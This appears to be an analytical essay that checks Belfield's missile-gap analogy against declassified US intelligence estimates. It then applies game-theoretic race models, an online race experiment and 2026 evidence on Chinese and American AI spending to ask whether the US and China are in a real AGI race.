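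The last two numbers referred to what Soviet industry could produce. The agencies repeated them in 1958, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, with a footnote saying that they had picked the quantities arbitrarily and were not estimating actual stockpiles. They also admitted having no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. Analysts nevertheless came to treat the capacity figures as a forecast. Ellsberg, who arrived at RAND that summer, remembered the secret prediction as several hundred missiles "almost certainly by 1960-61".

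From 1960 the agencies made real forecasts. The main ones are in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), approved that February, and its *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the August figures for mid-1961. The later counts in the last row are also American estimates, from September 1961 and October 1963. The October 1963 estimate is in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

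| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible at some point from mid-1960 to mid-1962 | No figure |
| 1958 | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150; Air Force 200; Army and Navy 50 | CIA 400; Air Force 700; Army and Navy 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100; Air Force at least 120; Army and Navy "a few" | 150–300; Air Force 550; Army and Navy 100–200 |
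| September 1961 | | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| Later count | 10–25 | 105–120 |

Everyone guessed too high in 1960, including the Army and Navy, though they came closest.

The February 1960 estimate fits poorly with Belfield's account. Every agency except Air Force intelligence agreed that there was no sign of a Soviet crash programme. If a mistaken race means wrongly believing that the rival is sprinting, the official mistake had largely ended 19 months before the gap did. The agencies still estimated a large number of missiles, though nobody had seen them. In August they could not positively identify a single launch site apart from the test range. They relied instead on Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits and their own "sense of the tempo" of the programme.

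The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right that the estimates were too high, but not finding missiles is only good evidence if the search would probably have found them, and in 1960 the agencies had not seen much of the Soviet Union.

### Where the four missiles came from

Following Ellsberg, Belfield writes that an estimate of 7 June 1961 found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in the north-west, against about forty American ones. His *Bulletin* article with Ruhl repeats this. But the June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 operational launchers. The number four appears in it as part of a minimum of "two to four" operational site-complexes, which the agencies thought reasonably good evidence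 supported. Each complex would probably have had four or six launchers. Belfield gives the document the title of its Annex C, which set out the evidence for the estimate.

The agencies dropped their claim of a missile gap on 21 September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They estimated that the Soviet force had 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for only a few, at the Tyuratam test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. Ellsberg's figure of four fits the low end of the range, and he may have heard it in a briefing or read it in a passage that is still classified. But it was not the agencies' published finding, and on their figures the American lead was at most four to one and possibly less than two to one, rather than ten to one.

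The new evidence came chiefly from Corona, the American reconnaissance satellite that first returned film in August 1960, though censors have removed the lines naming the source. According to Gresham's popular history, the agencies also used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. The new coverage gave them their first positive identification of ICBM bases. It also showed that bases in the field looked much like installations at the test ranges, so analysts knew what to look for. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty, which made the Army's argument from absence much stronger.

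The same evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had been building missiles quickly, but most of them could not reach the United States. The agencies counted about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, after what they called a vigorous three-year programme. They had already estimated this number correctly in June.

This weakens Ellsberg's conclusion that the tiny ICBM force "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest like Hitler's. The small force is still strong evidence against a Soviet plan to disarm the United States by surprise around 1960, which RAND especially feared. The agencies thought Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and press on with a better one, because the first was enormous, relied on railways and used fuel that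 could not be stored in the missile. Belfield treats this as a decision against an ICBM build-up, whereas the agencies saw it as a decision to wait for the better missile.

### What the fear added to the American programme

Belfield's estimate of a five-year acceleration is very hard to accept for the missiles themselves, given the dates. Atlas, the first American ICBM, became a development programme in 1954, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*. Eisenhower gave the ICBM "highest priority above all others" in research and development in September 1955, two years before Sputnik, according to the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). The first successful American test came in November 1958 by Belfield's own timeline, only a year after the Gaither Report.

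Fear of a Soviet lead influenced the 1955 decision, which included a warning of the "gravest" consequences if the Soviet Union got an ICBM well ahead of the United States. But the Soviet Union was in fact developing one, and tested it 15 months before the Americans succeeded with theirs. The race to develop an ICBM was therefore real, and the Americans' mistake was about how many the Soviet Union was deploying.

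The scare considerably increased the number of missiles the United States planned to deploy. In early August 1957 Eisenhower approved cuts to Titan, the second American ICBM, to save money. In January 1958, after the Soviet test and the Sputniks, he restored it to the highest priority, which now covered putting missiles into service as well as developing them. The planned force rose from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958 and 27 in January 1960. Minuteman, a smaller solid-fuel missile, was also on the priority list by August 1959.

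According to the foreword to the 1976 printing of the Gaither Report, the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes beyond a slight rise in defence spending, and Kennedy won the larger sums later. But Eisenhower's orders show that the build-up started before Kennedy took office, though not whether the Gaither panel, Sputnik or the Soviet test influenced Eisenhower most.

The American build-up continued after September 1961. According to Gresham, Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Belfield criticizes the planners for not slowing down, with some reason, but the September estimate did not predict that the Soviet force would stay small. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. The planners had less of an excuse by March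 1963, when the agencies reported in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they had found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers.

The scare probably gave the United States a considerably larger missile force, and gave it some of those missiles sooner, especially Titan. About five years passed between the scare of 1957 and the start of the Soviet build-up, but that interval is a poor measure of how much the scare sped up the arrival of ICBMs, since both countries were already close to having them.

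### Secrecy on both sides

Belfield's claim that secrecy sidelined the doubters is only partly right. The estimates record the Army and Navy's dissents, though these seem to have been lost at higher levels of government. In a July 1960 policy paper that cites the new NIE, the Executive Office of the President stated that Soviet ICBMs would be an extremely dangerous threat to bomber bases by 1961. The Army and Navy had forecast only a threat to cities by then.

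Soviet secrecy, unlike American secrecy, helps explain why the estimates were wrong in the first place. In Annex C the agencies described how the Soviet Union moved missile equipment at night, harassed or rerouted Western observers, and used false addresses to hide where missile troops were stationed. It would not even name its test ranges, though Western newspapers regularly did. Khrushchev announced in January 1959 that ICBMs were in series production, and boasted of turning them out "like sausages". The agencies could not check the boast because of Soviet concealment, and they assumed it had some basis.

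The government tightly restricted the September estimate, but Gilpatric made American superiority public a month later. The *Bulletin* article's claim that the truth stayed hidden for years is more accurate for the photographs and exact numbers than for American superiority itself.

Belfield says it is still unclear whether Kennedy believed in the gap or just found it useful against the Republicans. He could have honestly believed in it until September 1961, because in the June estimate the Soviet Union still had more ICBMs than the forty or so that Ellsberg counted on the American side. But there were doubts inside the new administration. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961), the secretary of defense had asked in March for all the evidence on Soviet missiles to be re-examined.

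The essay also exaggerates the role of the Gilpatric speech. Belfield presents the Tsar Bomba, the giant Soviet explosion of 30 October, as part of the immediate response to it. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. In the same address to the Party Congress, he withdrew his deadline for a German peace treaty, the gesture that Gilpatric supposedly rebuffed. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, had already described several weeks of Soviet measures meant partly to display military strength. The speech did not cause the test, though it may have soured relations before the Cuban crisis, as Belfield suggests.

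### Clearances and interests

Ellsberg called his clearances "my undoing", but the declassified record suggests that the problem was which secret estimates RAND's analysts saw. The full NIEs of 1960 showed that the agencies disagreed by a factor of three or four and had found no operational bases. RAND worked for the Air Force and does not appear on the distribution list of the June 1961 estimate. If its analysts got their numbers mainly from the Air Force, they were relying on the least accurate of the agencies' estimates.

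A reader commenting on the essay asked whether "mistake" was too kind a word, and whether arms makers had manipulated the RAND scientists. Belfield replied that Ellsberg had come to a similar view. In a podcast interview, Ellsberg described the Cold War as a marketing campaign for warplanes by companies such as Boeing and Lockheed, which had faced ruin when wartime orders stopped.

The estimates offer some support for a milder version of this. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, always gave the highest forecast for 1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Self-interest could therefore explain the accurate forecasts as easily as the inaccurate ones. It does not explain the State Department's estimate. The department had no missiles to buy, but in June 1961 it put the Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, above the main estimate. Its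 intelligence director also wanted policymakers to see a possible figure of 200, arguing that they needed to know the worst the evidence allowed.

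## Whether the warning fits AI: models, an experiment and evidence about rivals

Belfield's first lesson, to make sure you are in a race, assumes that better information about a rival makes people safer. Accurate information would have helped during the missile gap. But in formal models of races for dangerous technologies, information sometimes increases the danger.

### When knowing more about a rival helps

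Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

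where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes the disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* stands for enmity.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, enmity is 0.9, and both start at full safety. One considers cutting its safety to 0.9, which would put it slightly ahead but create a 10% chance of disaster if it won.

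| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| Chance of winning after cutting safety to 0.9 (a lead of 0.1) | 52% | 73% |
| Expected payoff from staying at full safety | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected payoff from cutting safety | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Cutting safety isn't worth the danger when luck matters a lot, but it is when a small lead nearly decides the race, and then the other state is tempted to cut safety too.

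Information about a rival's capability matters because it can affect whether states cut safety. Neither gains much by cutting it if they learn that they are far apart, but both may do so if they learn that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races in which both sides know each other's capability are safer than races in which each knows only its own, except when decisiveness is high. In their simulation, the result reverses when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6.

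In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had reached the gloomier conclusion that the danger increases as teams know more about each other. Their model, published in a journal in 2016, assumes that the best performer always wins, so it covers only the most decisive races.

Neither model includes a rival that isn't racing, which is the case Belfield cares about most. The closest case is a rival that turns out to be far behind, and there the models support him, because finding this out makes people safer. They support him less if the rival turns out to be level. Even then, the danger comes from both sides knowing they are level, so a government could still gain by gathering intelligence secretly.

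Decisiveness is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology extends an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into progress. This describes much of current AI, where developers have made steady gains by adding data and computing power, so the exception may well apply. Their missile gap example is less convincing. They repeat the figure of four Soviet missiles, which is below the intelligence agencies' estimate. Their model also concerns the risks of developing a new technology, whereas the American error was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed.

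*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when racers stop. Two firms, which could also represent two countries, advance a technology, and the danger ends only when both have stopped for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of technology. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops falls behind long before its rival finds out and stops too.

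Once the firms also doubt each other's good sense, faster monitoring means that a firm loses less by stopping first, since its rival will soon notice, but also loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. A plan to stop together can therefore fail. At middling levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first destroy an agreement to stop early and restore it only when monitoring becomes faster still.

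This model best supports Belfield in its treatment of belief. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, two sensible firms will race to ruin, even if neither is actually like that.

### An experiment in which players could see their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, many times what a single round paid.

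Unsafe moves increased the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything. This risk was highest for players who chose Unsafe every time, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than players facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

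The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but in the fullest analysis this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that none of these patterns proves that one move caused the next.

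The rules also made unsafe play unusually tempting. A lead of half a step guaranteed the prize, and both players could see the score. These conditions are close to the most dangerous case in the earlier models. But an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could harm everyone.

The experiment's main limitation for Belfield's argument is that players always saw their true positions and their opponent's last move, so nobody could wrongly believe that a rival was ahead. If people copy unsafe behaviour they can see, they might also copy unsafe behaviour they only imagine, but testing this would require giving some players false reports about their rivals.

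### Is China racing?

Belfield proposed watching a rival's talent, computing power, government spending and published research. Before applying these checks to China in late 2026, it helps to separate four questions: whether China is working on advanced AI, whether it is close to the United States, whether it is sprinting, and whether it is aiming at AGI.

China is certainly working on advanced AI. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies catching up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

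Chinese models are also close to American ones in performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). This estimate doesn't contradict the one based on test scores, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. Test scores also leave out models that companies keep private.

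With a gap of months, someone could reasonably put Chinese companies' chance of reaching AGI first above the 10% mark in Belfield's forecast, even if the Chinese government had not launched a sprint. An accurate view of the gap could still go with a mistaken belief that the government was sprinting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries choosing between pausing and racing, which is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. The incentive to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level. But if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each does better by pausing.

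The evidence for a Chinese sprint is much thinner, and the four checks give uneven help:

- **Computing power.** According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Huawei's capacity to produce AI chips was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and may fall to 2.2% in 2027. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. A shortage of chips shows that a sprint would be hard, but it can't show whether the government wants one.
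- **Spending.** The best-known figure is Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion, which it announced as a three-year programme. That is roughly $18 billion a year, while 0.4% of Chinese GDP is a little under $80 billion. Other companies' budgets and any secret state money would come on top.
- **Talent.** Belfield cited research from before 2022 which found that over 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay and generally did. This is too old to settle anything now. The large number of Chinese developers suggests competition for talent more than a single crash programme, though a state could fund several at once, as the Manhattan Project did with its methods.
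- **Published work.** Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This is the check that would have worked against Germany. It works less well on companies, which have commercial reasons both to publish and to keep quiet.

The best evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first comes from Alibaba. In late 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. The argument has some force, because if a Chinese company reaches AGI first, it may not matter much to anyone else that the government had not planned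 it.

The best argument on the other side is that the Chinese government does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Cambridge researcher, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the result. They also note that the US government has loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

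Several Chinese companies are close behind the American leaders, and at least one openly wants to build superintelligence, but there is no good public evidence that the Chinese government is running a crash programme to build it. Someone who argues that America needs a crash programme because China already has one is making the claim Belfield warned about.

### When companies are already racing

Belfield's benchmark of $84 billion was 0.4% of an American economy of about $21 trillion. The economy has since grown to about $30 trillion, so the same share would now be about $120 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reported combined capital spending of roughly $400 billion for 2025, much of it for AI. That is more than three times the updated benchmark, without a government program like the Manhattan Project.

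The comparison is rough because the $400 billion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, much of the AI equipment serves paying customers, and the companies duplicate one another's work. But individual projects are also approaching the benchmark. In 2024 Belfield predicted that the computing cluster for a GPT-6 generation of models would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, and OpenAI released GPT-6 in 2026.

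American AI companies already know they are racing each other, so the first lesson has little to offer them. Their problem is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh describe. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Both men could have perfect information about their rivals and still keep racing.

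The warning still applies to arguments about China. Belfield described how a false belief about a rival could lead a government to start a sprint. With a commercial sprint already under way, such a belief could instead stop a government from slowing it down. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If China isn't sprinting, rejecting regulation for that reason would sacrifice safety measures for very little benefit.

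Belfield's checks also give a different result when a Chinese analyst applies them to the United States. In 2026, that analyst would find American spending far above Belfield's threshold, a president who writes that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. The analyst could conclude with some confidence that the Americans were racing. A Chinese sprint in response would not be a mistaken race by Belfield's definition, even if American talk about an imaginary Chinese sprint had helped cause it.

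### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Commercial demand is an important one of several differences between AI and nuclear weapons that affect the argument. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb to the public, so without the war the United States might have waited years to build one. AI companies, by contrast, expect to make money whatever China does. A government sprint would therefore probably bring AGI forward by less than the Manhattan Project brought forward the bomb, which weakens the last step of Belfield's argument.

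Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than missiles. In the comments on *Are you really in a race?*, Ruhl similarly suggested that claims of superiority are harder to verify for software. This makes mistakes more likely and harder to correct. In 1961 photographs of empty sites ended the belief in a missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing.

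Outsiders can get some evidence about their rivals because frontier AI depends on large, visible buildings and few suppliers. Belfield calculates that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment. Outsiders can therefore estimate a rival's capabilities much better than its intentions.

Another commenter on the essay thought nuclear weapons might be the wrong comparison, because an AI weapon, like a biological weapon, could harm its maker. That shared danger gives rivals a reason to accept controls. The same commenter doubted that AI would produce a stable balance of terror, since one side's AGI might disable the others with little loss to itself. That chance of total victory gives rivals a reason to race, even though the danger of losing control is a reason to cooperate.

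The most serious objection is that when the main danger is losing control of AI, any rival can seem to justify racing, because anyone who trusts their own caution more than other people's has a reason to go first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could later use part of that lead for safety.

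The argument leaves out how the rival reacts. Suppose that, left alone, a rival would work slowly and have a 15% chance of causing a disaster. If you race it, both of you hurry. You have a 60% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 20% if you win and 30% if the rival wins. The total risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that entering a race can increase the risk even if you are more careful than the rival and more likely to win. Racing makes more sense if the rival would have hurried anyway, so Belfield's question about whether the rival is sprinting matters here too.

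Aschenbrenner's plan needs a large lead to work, and the current gap is small. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built superintelligence, or that the present administration would use a lead to work on safety.

### Belfield's allied project

In his paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield ranks the allied partnership, private companies and a national project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding harmful competition. A national project comes first only on security, and private companies come first only on feasibility.

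His main worry about a national project is that it would provoke other states to race. He says people often ask him whether the United States should include its allies "when" it does a Manhattan Project for AI. His answer accepts more of that question's premise than readers of the 2022 essay might expect.

The proposal avoids the exact mistake the essay describes. His case for including allies and companies rests on shared costs, access to resources such as chips and energy, and a structure that he thinks would make the project safer. None of these reasons depends on China racing to build AI. The project would also grow in stages rather than as a crash programme, starting with a pilot whose results would guide later investment.

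The proposal fits the essay's concerns less well from China's point of view. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks an allied project could signal peaceful intentions better than a national one, but China would still face most of the world's leading chip makers and AI companies working together under American leadership. Agreements with adversaries come only in the fifth and last phase, after the partnership has absorbed the remaining Western projects. Until then, China would have to judge the project mainly by its size and speed, and it would look like a sprint by the test in Belfield's own essay.
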